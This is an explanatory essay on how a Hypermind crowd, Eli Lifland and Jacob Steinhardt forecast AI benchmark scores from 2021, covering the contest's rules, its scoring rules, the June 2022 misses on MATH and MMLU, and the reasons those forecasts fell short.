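# How the Hypermind crowd, Jacob Steinhardt and Eli Lifland forecast AI benchmark scores from 2021

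## The 2021 contest: questions, forecasters and scoring

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and his research group commissioned a forecasting contest on progress in artificial intelligence. Participants on the crowd forecasting platform Hypermind predicted the best scores that AI systems would reach on four benchmarks (fixed sets of test problems) by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The crowd's forecasts can be compared with those of Eli Lifland, a participant who published his own, and with what Steinhardt said he expected.

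The contest drew attention because nearly every forecaster did badly at the first deadline. On MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition mathematics, the crowd expected the best score in June 2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%. The crowd had not expected a score that high until about 2025. In *Minerva*, a forum thread about the Google language model that set the record, Yuhuai Tony Wu (2022) listed the score as a result that "was predicted to happen in 2025". A year later, in *Language models surprised us*, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper (2023) used the contest as their numerical evidence that the pace of progress had surprised experts as well as journalists.

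### Questions, money and rules

Steinhardt announced the contest's forecasts on 18 August 2021 in *Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting*, on his blog. The contest had six questions. Two dealt with what he called geopolitical aspects of AI, such as whether the largest machine learning experiments in the United States would stay bigger than those in China. The other four were about benchmarks: MATH; MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects; adversarial CIFAR-10, a test of image classifiers under attack; and Something Something v2, a video recognition test. Forecasters answered each question for four deadlines, so the benchmarks produced sixteen forecasts.

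Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation with a large AI risk programme, funded the contest. Steinhardt later guessed that the main effect of this funding was that he chose Hypermind over Good Judgment, the company that certifies "superforecasters". The prize pool was $5,000 per question, or $30,000 in all, with more money for later deadlines, from $3,000 for 2022 to $12,000 for 2025. Participants could enter until the end of September 2021 (Steinhardt, 2022, *AI Forecasting: One Year In*). Hypermind took forecasts again in the summer of 2022 for the remaining years, so the crowd made both an early and a late forecast for June 2023, and the two are very different.

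The rules, which Steinhardt (2022) reproduces in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, were fairly generous about what counted. The answer to each question was the highest score an eligible model had achieved by the deadline. On MATH, a model could write out its working before answering, and its developers could train it in any way that did not use the test problems. On MMLU, they could not train it specifically on MMLU data. The model could stay secret as long as its score appeared in a published paper or through an AI company's official channel. Steinhardt decided ambiguous MATH results, and the organisers deferred to a public leaderboard for MMLU.

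Steinhardt was a co-author of MATH, his student Dan Hendrycks was first author of both MATH and MMLU, and from 2022 Steinhardt was forecasting a question that he would also resolve. He called this "a bit sketchy" but expected most cases to be clear. Most were, but the rules left some room for dispute. In August 2023 a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code. Readers of Steinhardt's second annual review, *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023), argued over whether such a score should count. One who had helped collect the human scores on MATH said that contests of this kind forbid calculators and that a clarification in early 2022 had ruled out tools, because a short script can try a thousand candidate answers and remove the need for insight. Another replied that the question text on Metaculus, a separate forecasting platform that had copied the contest's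 questions, contained no such rule.

### Where the benchmarks stood

In *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) collected 12,500 problems from mathematics competitions, each with a worked solution. A model has to produce the final answer rather than choose from options. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues found that accuracy rose only slowly as models grew, and concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms, not just scale. Forecasters who accepted that conclusion had a reason to predict low scores.

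For comparison, the MATH team tested computer science undergraduates, who scored between 40% and 90%. That range may make the problems look harder than they are. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Cotra and Piper's post, pointed out that each student had one hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand. After reading through the dataset, he thought that many of the questions, perhaps most, only required plugging numbers into a known method.

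MMLU draws its questions from sources such as practice papers for graduate admission tests and Advanced Placement exams. Random guessing scores about 25%, and the benchmark's authors put expert level at 89.8%. The starting point in 2021 is oddly hard to pin down, because different accounts give different numbers:

- Cotra and Piper use 44%. This is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in "few-shot" mode: the model sees a handful of worked examples in its prompt and gets no further training. The leaderboard has it at 43.9%.
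- Lifland gave the state of the art as 49.8% in his commentary on the contest. No leaderboard entry matches that. The closest is UnifiedQA, a smaller model that its developers had trained on many other question-answering datasets, at 48.9%, so he may have swapped two digits.
- The highest entry, 53.9%, is GPT-3 again, this time after fine-tuning, which means extra training on examples of the task. Whether it would have been eligible depends on which examples, given the ban on MMLU data.

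The crowd's forecast of 57% for June 2022 was 13 points above the first baseline but only 3 above the last, so how bold it looks depends on which baseline is used.

The two vision benchmarks got much less discussion afterwards. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. In the adversarial version, an attacker changes each image slightly to make the classifier fail, and the score is the share of images it still labels correctly. This was the contest's only question about robustness, so no other question bears on whether AI systems were becoming more reliable as well as more capable. In Something Something v2, a model has to name the action in short clips of people doing things with everyday objects.

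### What a forecast looked like

Each participant drew a probability distribution over the possible scores, a curve that was higher where they thought the result was more likely. Hypermind limited how wide the curve could be on some questions. It then merged each question's curves into one crowd distribution.

Suppose a forecaster predicts next year's best score on some test with a bell curve centred on 30%, giving a 5% chance of a score below 20% and a 5% chance of one above 40%. The median forecast is 30%, because the forecaster thinks the score is equally likely to be above or below that, and the 90% interval runs from 20% to 40%. If the score turns out to be 35%, it falls at the 79th percentile of the forecast, because the forecaster put about 79% of the probability below it. A percentile near 50 means the median was close to the result, relative to the stated uncertainty, while one near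 0 or 100 means the forecaster thought a result that extreme was very unlikely.

A single miss proves little, because a good forecaster's 90% intervals should miss one time in ten. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies over many forecasts. About 90% of results should fall inside the 90% intervals, and the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles of the forecast distributions. In *Personal forecasting retrospective* (2022), Lifland reports that his yes-or-no forecasts on Metaculus were well calibrated, if perhaps slightly underconfident. But when he had to give a distribution over a quantity there, as the Hypermind contest also required, too many results landed in regions he had thought very unlikely. He concluded that his tails were "on average, not long enough".

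The usual way to merge forecasts is to take a plain average. If one person gives a 2% chance that a score will pass some threshold and another gives 10%, the average is 6%. Nuño Sempere (2021), in *Forecasting Newsletter*, relayed an argument for taking the geometric mean of the odds instead, which here gives about 4.5%. However many people take part, both methods give a result between the lowest and highest forecasts, so neither can give an outcome a sizeable probability if every participant gave it almost none.

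### Scoring rules

Steinhardt said Hypermind's forecasters typically earned money according to a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is "proper" if a forecaster expects to get their best score by reporting what they believe.

Some scoring rules look sensible but reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule under which your score is the probability you gave to what happened. If you believe an event has a 70% chance and report a probability p, your expected score is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which equals 0.3 + 0.4p. This rises with p, so you maximize it by claiming to be certain. If your score is instead the logarithm of the probability you gave to what happened, your expected score is 0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is highest when you report your actual belief, p = 0.7.

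Similarly, the log score for a quantity is ln f(x), where f(x) is the height of the forecaster's probability density curve at the result x. Higher scores are better. Only the height at x matters, so a forecaster gets no credit for putting a lot of probability nearby.

The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, does give that credit. If F(y) is the probability that the forecaster gave to a benchmark score of y or less, a perfect forecast would have F jump from 0 to 1 at the result. The CRPS squares the gap between F and that step at every y and adds up the squares along the whole scale. It is in the same units as the benchmark score, here percentage points, and lower is better. For a forecaster who names one number with complete certainty, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the result.

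Both rules are proper, but they score a bad miss very differently. The table shows how the forecaster from the earlier example, and a second one with the same median but an interval twice as wide, would score on an ordinary result and on a very surprising one.

| 90% interval | Result | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 35% | −3.1 | 3.0 |
| 10% to 50% | 35% | −3.5 | 3.7 |
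| 20% to 40% | 60% | −14.9 | 26.6 |
| 10% to 50% | 60% | −6.5 | 23.2 |

The wider forecast scores slightly worse in the ordinary case under either rule. In the shock, it scores much better than the narrower forecast under the log score but only modestly better under the CRPS, because both forecasts were a long way off by that measure. The ranking of two forecasters who both missed badly can therefore depend on the scoring rule.

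Witkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, note that proper scoring rules reward honesty when the organiser pays forecasters their scores, which rarely happens outside experimental labs. Most real contests rank people instead, and if only the top places win prize money, it can make sense to report a bolder forecast than you believe. The Hypermind participants shared a fixed prize pool, so one person's gain was another's loss. It is hard to say how much this distorted their forecasts. Lifland complained that the arrangement discouraged people from sharing their reasoning and that the question pages had very little of it.

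### Three kinds of record

The crowd's forecasts have the fullest record, with a complete probability distribution for every benchmark and year. It is less clear who took part. Cotra and Piper call the participants superforecasters. Strictly, that title belongs to people Good Judgment has certified, but Steinhardt has used it for any generalist with a strong record. As far as Lifland could tell, anyone could enter. Steinhardt counted 60 to 70 participants, while Lifland reports finishing 70th out of 146 in the 2022 round. Steinhardt's count may refer to a single question.

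Lifland was a strong generalist forecaster, though not a certified superforecaster, as he pointed out when Steinhardt called him one. He belonged to Samotsvety, a forecasting group whose team won the first two seasons of the tournament now known as INFER, and by 2022 he ranked first on its overall individual leaderboard. On Good Judgment Open, a public platform, his average Brier score (the squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better) was 0.23, compared with a median of 0.301 for other forecasters on the same questions. He admits that this overstates his skill a bit, because he sometimes chose questions where the crowd looked wrong. His record on AI was less impressive. He ranked 15th in a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, which he thought "not great".

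Lifland's write-up of the Hypermind questions was out by 1 October 2021, when Sempere linked to it. It shows his distributions next to the crowd's and explains some of his reasons. He asked readers to look mainly at the medians, since he would have made every distribution substantially wider if the platform had let him. His forecasts were not independent of the crowd's, because he could see its numbers and his own entry was a small part of them.

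Steinhardt recorded no numerical forecasts of his own in 2021, only reactions to the crowd's. In his August post, he wrote that the crowd expected faster progress than he had on mathematics and broad specialised knowledge. The crowd's median forecast for MATH in 2025 was 52%, and he was "not sure the top end of my range would have included 50%". But he never wrote that range down, he had already seen the crowd's forecast, and he said in the same passage that he assumed the forecasters were right and he was wrong. He first registered numerical forecasts in July 2022, after the first deadline had passed, and only for MATH and MMLU.

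Only two forecasts can be scored for June 2022, the crowd's and Lifland's. Both answered the same questions through the same interface, so their medians, intervals and percentiles are directly comparable. In 2021, Steinhardt expected slower progress than the crowd did, but there is no median or curve of his to score. He would probably have done worse than the crowd in 2022, but we can't say by how much.

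## The June 2022 results: the crowd, Lifland and Steinhardt compared

In June 2022, the best scores beat the crowd's median forecast on three of the four benchmarks and fell short of it on one. The errors differed greatly in size, as the figures from Steinhardt's first annual review show:

| Benchmark | Crowd's median forecast | Result | Result minus forecast | Inside the crowd's 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
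| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 points | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 points | No |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 points | Yes |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 points | Yes |

The crowd expected the record on MATH to rise about 6 points from 6.9% in 2021, but it rose 43 points. The crowd's median forecasts were 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025.

The system that achieved it was Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) describe in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They took PaLM, a general language model from Google, and trained it further on web pages and scientific papers containing mathematics. Minerva wrote 64 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer counted as its answer. With one attempt per problem it scored 33.6%, more than 20 points above the crowd's median. Lewkowycz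 and colleagues also tested two much weaker systems, and both beat the crowd's median. A version of Minerva about a sixtieth of the size scored 14.1% with one attempt, and OpenAI's latest public model at the time scored 19.1%.

Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind, held the MMLU record. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced the model in March, reports a score of 67.6%, a tenth of a point above Steinhardt's figure and already higher than the crowd's median for June 2023, which was 63.4%. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had already beaten the crowd's median for June 2022 in December 2021, when it scored 60.0%, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). It was therefore clear half a year before the deadline that the crowd's median was too low. The record MATH score, by contrast, came out on the last day that counted.

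Two of the four results fell outside the crowd's 90% intervals. If the crowd had been well calibrated and the results independent, the chance of two or more misses would have been about 5%. But language models set the record on both MATH and MMLU, so a surprise in language models would tend to affect both results. If the forecasts for those two benchmarks always missed together, the chance would be about 11%. The MMLU miss is also less clear-cut than the MATH miss, because Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be. Lifland thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that his own MMLU interval would have contained the result without that limit, and that the same might be true of the crowd's. The two vision results were somewhat towards the edges of the crowd's distributions, but the crowd had given scores like those a reasonable amount of probability.

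### Lifland's forecasts

Lifland wrote in 2021 that he expected slower progress than the crowd did on every question about the speed of progress, which was all but the one comparing the United States and China. He called MATH "an extremely challenging dataset" and was sceptical of the progress the crowd projected by 2025. He was also more pessimistic than the crowd on MMLU, but by a smaller margin. He published his distributions as charts, and his commentary gives the direction of each disagreement but not his medians.

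If the directions held for June 2022 as well as for the later deadlines, they still narrow down his medians. A record can't fall, so his MATH median must have been between the existing 6.9% and the crowd's 12.7%, which makes his error between 38 and 43 points, compared with the crowd's 38. On MMLU he believed the record was 49.8%, so his median was between that and the crowd's 57.1%, and his error was between 10 and 18 points. He was further off than the crowd on both, but on MATH by at most 6 points, which is very little when both missed by around 40. On Something Something v2, where progress also beat the crowd's median, a lower forecast would again have been worse.

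Lifland's pessimism should have helped him on adversarial CIFAR-10, where the crowd expected too much progress, though this too is an inference. Any median between 62.8% and 70.4% would have been closer to the result than the crowd's, so he could only have done worse by going below 62.8%. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, give 65.87% as the best score that researchers had already reached on a common version of this test. If the contest used that version, a forecast of slower progress than the crowd's was bound to be closer. This would be weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster who expects slow progress everywhere will do well on any benchmark that stalls.

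Lifland placed 70th out of 146 in the 2022 round, which he described as slightly above average "despite missing badly on 2 of the questions". Those misses didn't put him far behind most other participants, presumably because most of them missed badly too. But the rank doesn't show whether he beat the crowd's combined forecast, which is harder to beat than a typical participant because combining forecasts cancels out some individual errors. It also doesn't show how he did on any one benchmark, since good forecasts on the contest's two questions about computing power could have made up for losses on MATH.

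It is also unclear how many of the 146 answered every question. The two DeepMind papers that compared their models with the crowd's MMLU forecast put the number of forecasters at 77 and 73, about half of those in the ranking. If many people answered only some of the questions, Lifland's place may partly reflect how many he answered.

Steinhardt's review used Lifland's MATH forecast as evidence that a skilled forecaster had been just as surprised as the crowd. It said the result was even more of an outlier for Lifland than for the crowd, and printed a chart of his forecast. Lifland replied that the chart was for another question. He posted the right one, which he said was "not really more flattering", and called his forecast "quite poor". The printed chart therefore doesn't support Steinhardt's comparison with the crowd, but his broader point that the result surprised a skilled forecaster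 still holds.

Lifland added that he hadn't used the maximum width on this question. He would probably have given high scores more weight if Hypermind had let him combine several curves, as Metaculus did. Even then, he was 90% confident the result would still have been above his 95th percentile.

### Steinhardt and the median researcher

Steinhardt's remarks from August 2021 suggest that he would have made the same mistake. He wrote that he would be "pretty impressed" by a system that got more than half of the MATH problems right, and "super-impressed" by one that got 80%. The crowd's forecasts rose faster each year, and he noted that 80% by about 2028 would fit that trend. This seemed "wild" to him, and he wanted to know the forecasters' reasoning.

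These remarks are about 2025 and later, so they are only indirect evidence of what he expected for June 2022. If he was below the crowd for that year too, the existing record gives his median the same lower bound as Lifland's, and his error on MATH would have been at most 6 points larger than the crowd's. Even a wide range probably wouldn't have included the actual result. He doubted that his range for 2025 would have reached 50%, and a range for 2022 would presumably have ended well below that.

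Steinhardt also argued that the median machine learning researcher would have done even worse. The crowd had underestimated progress, and he had written before the results came in that he expected less than the crowd did. He had only impressions to support his view that most researchers expected even less. He described his own views on AI progress as "somewhat more aggressive" than the median researcher's, and some of his students thought they were "much more aggressive". He also recalled that when his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do. He had been somewhat worried about that himself.

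One person calling a dataset pointless is weak evidence of what the median researcher thought. The MATH paper's pessimism about scale is slightly better evidence, but Steinhardt co-wrote the paper, so it adds little independent support. Researchers who were training large language models may also have expected much more than those who weren't, and nobody had asked either group for forecasts.

Steinhardt acknowledged this gap and suggested that researchers who wanted to "defend their honor" should register forecasts for the following year. He was less careful soon afterwards in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, where he summarised his review as arguing that most people, himself included, had significantly underestimated progress. He may well be right about the median researcher, but the contest did not test this.

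### Whether to defer to the crowd

Steinhardt and Lifland both expected slower progress than the crowd. When Steinhardt saw the crowd's forecasts, he accepted them and wrote that he now expected more progress over the next four years than he had before. Lifland thought Steinhardt was deferring too much to the crowd, given that anyone could apparently enter the contest, and kept his own forecasts below the crowd's.

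On MATH and MMLU, deferring to the crowd would have helped both Lifland and Steinhardt. When the crowd's forecast lies between a forecaster's and the result, any move towards the crowd reduces the forecaster's error. Adopting the crowd's forecast reduces it the most, by the gap between the two forecasts. For example, a forecaster with a median of 10% on MATH would have missed by 40.3 points. Moving halfway to the crowd would have cut this to about 39 points, and copying the crowd to 37.6. On MMLU, copying the crowd would have cut the error of a forecaster at 53% from 14.5 points to 10.4. That improvement is more useful, but the result was still outside the crowd's 90% interval.

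Lifland may have been right to doubt the crowd, since its forecasts for these two benchmarks were poor and it's reasonable to worry about a contest anyone can enter. But doubting a contest's entrants is no reason to think their forecasts are too high rather than too low. Lifland went lower because MATH looked so hard, and that judgement was wrong. He later wrote that he should trust his scepticism somewhat less. He also moved his median date for an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033.

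On adversarial CIFAR-10, moving towards the crowd would probably have made Lifland's forecast worse. Deferring to the crowd did better on the other three benchmarks, but two of those wins came from the same surprise about language models, and the third was worth at most a few points. This is weak evidence for a general policy of trusting crowds.

The same caution applies to the idea that forecasters always expect too little progress. When a reader suggested that the pattern of misses meant we should expect human-level AI sooner, Lifland replied that so few data points didn't justify a strong update. An earlier analysis of AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that forecasters there expected more progress than occurred. Lifland thought MATH and MMLU were more relevant than the average Metaculus question, but not by enough to strongly outweigh that finding.

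### The robustness result

Steinhardt found the shortfall on adversarial CIFAR-10 "somewhat worrying" because he thought it suggested that the capabilities of machine learning systems were progressing quickly but their safety properties slowly.

Progress on this kind of robustness seems to have been slow. Rebuffi and colleagues used a version of the test in which the attacker can change each colour value in an image by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, which is generally too little for a person to notice. They wrote in March 2021 that improvements had slowed dramatically over the previous two years. The best score at the time, 65.87%, came from a model that other DeepMind work had described in 2020. If the contest measured the same thing, the record rose by less than a percentage point between March 2021 and June 2022, while the crowd expected it to rise by about 4.5.

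In 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues had just raised the best score from about 57% to 64% for models trained without extra images, the largest jump in that setting in two years. Forecasters who knew of this might reasonably have expected more jumps like it.

This result is weak evidence about safety in general. The score was within the crowd's 90% interval, so the crowd had considered a shortfall of that size plausible. The benchmark also tests only image classifiers, so a language model could become much more honest, or much less willing to help with dangerous requests, without affecting the score.

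The capabilities half of Steinhardt's comparison is also uneven. The score on video recognition, a capability, beat the crowd's median by only 2.3 points, a smaller error than the crowd made on robustness. Most of the apparent contrast between fast capabilities and slow safety therefore comes from MATH and MMLU, where language models did so well. People have nonetheless cited the result as evidence about safety forecasts in general. When a reader in a later forum discussion asked which safety predictions a commenter meant, the commenter confirmed that the source was Steinhardt's 2022 review, which covered only one safety benchmark, robustness.

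## Why the first-year forecasts missed, and why averaging helped little

After the misses on MATH and MMLU, Steinhardt asked whether progress had really been surprising or the forecasters had just done a bad job. In his first annual review, he wrote that Hypermind's interface, the low pay and the participants' skill could each plausibly have hurt the forecasts, but he thought progress was still surprising after accounting for them. Minerva's release date and the forecasters' reasoning are two other possible explanations, and the reasoning seems to explain the most.

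### The cap on width

Hypermind capped each forecast's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the curve spreads around its centre. The cap differed between questions, and Lifland thought it was arbitrary. In his notes on MMLU he wrote, "Why is the max SD so low???" Another participant, commenting on Steinhardt's second review, recalled that the cap had "massively constrained some predictions".

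The cap might be why the MMLU result fell outside the crowd's 90% interval, though Lifland estimated only a 40% chance that his own forecast would have included the result if his interval had been wider. The cap explains very little of the miss on MATH, because Lifland hadn't reached it there.

Widening a forecast doesn't help much when its centre is this far off, as an invented example shows. Suppose a forecaster's curve for the MATH score was a normal distribution centred on the crowd's 12.7%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The result, 50.3%, is 7.5 standard deviations above that centre. The table compares this forecast with one twice as wide and one that combines two curves.

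| Invented forecast for MATH | Log score (higher is better) | CRPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 12.7%, standard deviation 5 points | −30.8 | 34.8 |
| Centre 12.7%, standard deviation 10 points | −10.3 | 32.0 |
| 90% weight on the first curve, 10% on a curve with centre 35% and standard deviation 15 points | −6.4 | 31.1 |

Doubling the width improves the log score by about 20, because the penalty for a miss is half the square of its distance in standard deviations. The CRPS improves by only 8%, because the centre of the forecast is still 37.6 points from the result. The second forecaster gave a score of 50.3% or more a chance of about 1 in 12,000, and so would have been almost as surprised as the first.

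For the result to fall just inside the 90% interval, the standard deviation would have to be about 23 points. But a normal curve that wide, centred on 12.7%, puts 29% of its probability on scores below zero. When a record is close to the bottom of the scale, a forecaster who wants to allow for a big jump needs a curve with a longer tail on the high side.

The third forecast has the kind of shape that Lifland said he would probably have used if he could. The extra curve limits the penalty for missing a large jump, and it would have lowered the forecaster's log score by only about 0.1 if the result had been 12.7%. A better interface could therefore have made the crowd's log score on MATH much less bad, but only if participants already thought a large jump was possible, and it would have done little for their medians.

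### Pay

Steinhardt calculated an average payout of about $20 per forecaster for each question and deadline by dividing the $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark by 60 to 70 participants, then by four deadlines. But he noted that the later deadlines paid more, so $20 is too high for 2022. The 2022 prizes totaled $3,000 over six questions, or $500 per question, which is about $8 per person with 65 participants. If all 146 people in Lifland's ranking answered every question, the average was less than $3.50.

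Skilled forecasters could expect to win more than the average, but few people would spend a day reading machine learning papers for sums like these. Nuño Sempere (2023) writes in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even well-funded platforms pay badly, so forecasting tends to be a hobby and people do fairly little research before they answer.

Low effort on its own would explain why the forecasts were inaccurate, but not why they were too low. There are two suggestions for how it might have pushed them down. The participant who complained about the cap also remembered that Hypermind plotted the current scores, and guessed that this anchored ignorant forecasters to low numbers. Sempere suggests that people who practise on short-term questions learn to expect slow change. For example, if a catastrophe has a 2% chance of happening each year, it will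 take 50 years on average to happen, and until then a forecaster who always says 0% will have a better record than one who says 2%.

Both effects may have played some part. But the crowd's median forecast was that the MATH record would nearly double in a year. That was faster progress than Lifland expected, though he had researched the questions enough to publish a commentary on them, and faster than Steinhardt expected, though he had helped create the benchmark. If laziness were the main problem, people who had thought harder about MATH would probably have given higher forecasts.

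### Skill and the Samotsvety check

Steinhardt's opinion of the participants fell over time. In 2022 he argued that they didn't lack any obvious expertise, since they had done better than him and probably better than the median researcher. The comparison with researchers was a weak test, because the "forecasts" he had in mind came from informal hallway conversations, as he explained a year later. In a later discussion he said that the participants "seemed not super good at AI questions", or else weren't trying hard enough.

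He had better evidence from a forecast he had commissioned separately. He paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500, at a high hourly rate, to predict the best MATH score in 2026. He chose the group for its track record and its interest in AI. The forecasters used Elicit, a tool that let them draw any distribution they liked. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026, which means they had given only about a 25% chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher.

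The forecasters in this check had no width cap, and their pay and skill were much less of a concern, but they still expected slow progress. Their median for 2026 must have been below 50.3%, whereas the Hypermind crowd's median for 2025 was 52%. The better-paid specialists therefore seem to have been more pessimistic about MATH than the contest's participants. They did allow for much higher scores, which suggests that better conditions improved the width of the forecast more than its centre.

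Samotsvety forecast only 2026, so Steinhardt had to infer that the result would have been much further out in the tail of a forecast for 2022. The inference is safe, since a record that passes 50.3% by 2022 has also passed it by 2026, but it doesn't give a percentile. The check also wasn't fully independent of the other forecasts, because Samotsvety's *Team achievements* page lists Lifland as a member. Steinhardt didn't name the forecasters, so it is unclear whether Lifland was one of them. Even if he wasn't, members of a small group who forecast together are likely to share some assumptions.

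Superforecasters made a similar mistake in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which collected forecasts from them and from domain experts in 2022. In the first stage, around the time Google released Minerva, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, less than 5 points above Minerva's score. Steinhardt attributed this to their failure to predict Minerva, though he allowed that some may have run out of time.

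Hypermind's participants may well have been weaker than the best available forecasters, but people with stronger records probably would have missed on MATH too.

### The day Minerva appeared

Steinhardt says Google released the Minerva result on 30 June, the day the 2022 questions resolved, while Cotra and Piper date the paper to 29 June. The result counted on either date, but if Google had published it a couple of days later, the comparison on MATH would have been very different.

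Without Minerva, the best published score would still have been about 7%, the same as when the benchmark came out. The crowd's median would have been almost 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. Lifland would presumably have been closer, and his scepticism about MATH would have looked like good judgement. Whether he beat the crowd on this question depended on when Minerva was published.

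The 7% figure understated what language models could do by then. Cotra and Piper note that the Minerva paper also mentions an unpublished result of about 20%. OpenAI's public model would have beaten the crowd's median if someone had published its score in time. Forecasters had to predict both how good models would get and whether anyone would publish their scores before the deadline. A sensible forecast might therefore have had two peaks, one near the old record and one well above it, which is another reason a single bell curve was a poor fit.

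The timing of Minerva's release also matters much less over a longer period, because its score was far above the medians the crowd gave in 2021 for the next two years as well. A short delay would have moved the large miss from the first year to the second. The MMLU miss doesn't depend on the deadline, because DeepMind had already published the record score in March 2022.

### What the forecasters overlooked

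In his 2022 retrospective, Lifland thought he had made two mistakes on both MATH and MMLU. He had underestimated how many easy improvements researchers would find after GPT-3 drew attention to language models, and he had given too little weight to how quickly scores on new language benchmarks tend to rise. His example was SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks on which models passed human performance in about a year and a half.

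The two record-setting systems fit the first part of this diagnosis well. Minerva's score came partly from voting, which takes the most common answer from many attempts and needs no further training. Lewkowycz and colleagues explain that voting works because there are many ways to get a problem wrong but usually very few ways to get it right, so wrong answers are more spread out than right ones. Even if a model is right only a third of the time, the correct answer can still win the vote as long as no single wrong answer comes up as often.

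Voting added almost 17 points to the largest model's score, more than the crowd's entire median forecast. By comparison, increasing Minerva's size from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters raised its single-attempt score by only 6 points. The gain from voting was limited, since 64 solutions per problem already gave 97% of the accuracy of much larger samples, but it was still available when the contest opened.

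Chinchilla, which set the MMLU record, also benefited from a fairly simple change. DeepMind made it a quarter the size of its predecessor, Gopher, and trained it on about four times as much text. Chinchilla used roughly the same amount of computation as Gopher but scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU.

Forecasters in 2021 could have noticed that researchers had barely started on MATH and allowed for improvements they couldn't name, even if it would be unfair to expect them to have predicted these particular methods. Owain Evans, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in a comment on Steinhardt's review. As far as he remembered, the only MATH results at the time came from GPT-2 with fine-tuning and GPT-3 with a few examples in the prompt. Neither model wrote out its reasoning first or used the most common of several answers. With so few attempts to go on, he thought, forecasters should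 have had much wider distributions, with more than a 5% chance of even an 80% score. He acknowledged that he was saying this in hindsight.

Evans also suggested a reason to expect sudden jumps in mathematics. Many problems share the same basic steps, so a model that becomes reliable at two-digit arithmetic or elementary algebra can suddenly solve a lot of them. A model with a low score might therefore lack only one or two basic skills and be close to solving most of the problems. Lifland had expected slow progress partly because the dataset was difficult, but difficulty for people is weak evidence of how many separate skills a model lacks.

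To estimate how fast scores rise, Evans proposed looking at how scores on other benchmarks changed after their release. He mentioned LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. The best score there rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That is very close to what happened on MATH, but he chose the example after seeing the MATH result. SuperGLUE is also memorable because progress on it was fast. Evans wanted someone to plot the scores for many benchmarks, and Lifland said he hadn't seen a thorough analysis either. A fair sample would need to include long periods without progress as well as jumps, since MATH itself went well over a year without a published improvement before Minerva.

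These mistakes still explain more than the contest's design does. They apply to both language benchmarks, they explain why the forecasts were too low rather than just inaccurate, and well-paid experts could make them as easily as hobbyists. Sempere similarly argues that in AI forecasting generally, careful updating on evidence doesn't help much if you aren't considering the correct hypothesis. In 2021, few people seem to have seriously considered that a general language model, trained on more mathematical text and using some simple tricks, might soon solve half of MATH.

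### Why averaging couldn't fix it

How far individual errors cancel out in a crowd's forecast depends on how the forecasts are spread around the result, and there is an exact formula for this. If several people each give one number and the crowd's forecast is the mean of those numbers, then:

**crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − spread**

The spread is the average squared distance of the individual forecasts from their mean. The formula holds because each person's error is the sum of two parts, the distance from the forecast to the mean and the distance from the mean to the result. Squaring that sum gives the square of each part plus a cross term, which averages to zero across everyone because the distances above and below the mean cancel.

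Three invented MATH forecasts of 8%, 12% and 18% have a mean of 12.7%, the same as the crowd's median. With a result of 50.3%, their average squared error is 1,433 and their variance is 17, so the squared error of their mean is 1,416. Averaging removes about 1% of the error. If the result had been 13%, their average squared error would have been 17.0, and averaging would have removed more than 99% of it. The forecasts differ from each other by the same amount in both cases. Averaging helps much more at 13% because some forecasts are too high and others too low, while at 50.3% they are all far too low.

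More disagreement couldn't have changed this much either. The forecasts had to lie between the existing record of 6.9% and 100%. If their mean was 12.7%, the largest possible spread is about 506, which would occur if 6% of people said 100% and everyone else said 6.9%. Even in that unrealistic case, averaging would remove only 26% of the average squared error. On MMLU, where the crowd missed by only 10.4 points, averaging would remove about 14% if the spread were the same as in the invented example.

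Hypermind combined whole curves rather than single numbers, so the formula is only a guide to what happened there, but combining curves has a similar problem. For the MATH result to fall inside the crowd's 90% interval, the crowd had to give scores of 50.3% or more at least a 5% chance. If Hypermind took a plain average, the crowd would have just reached 5% if, for example, a quarter of the participants gave such scores a 20% chance and the rest gave them none. One participant out of 65 who was certain of a score that high would have added only 1.5 percentage points. The contest could therefore have included a few people with unusually good judgement without their changing the crowd's forecast much.

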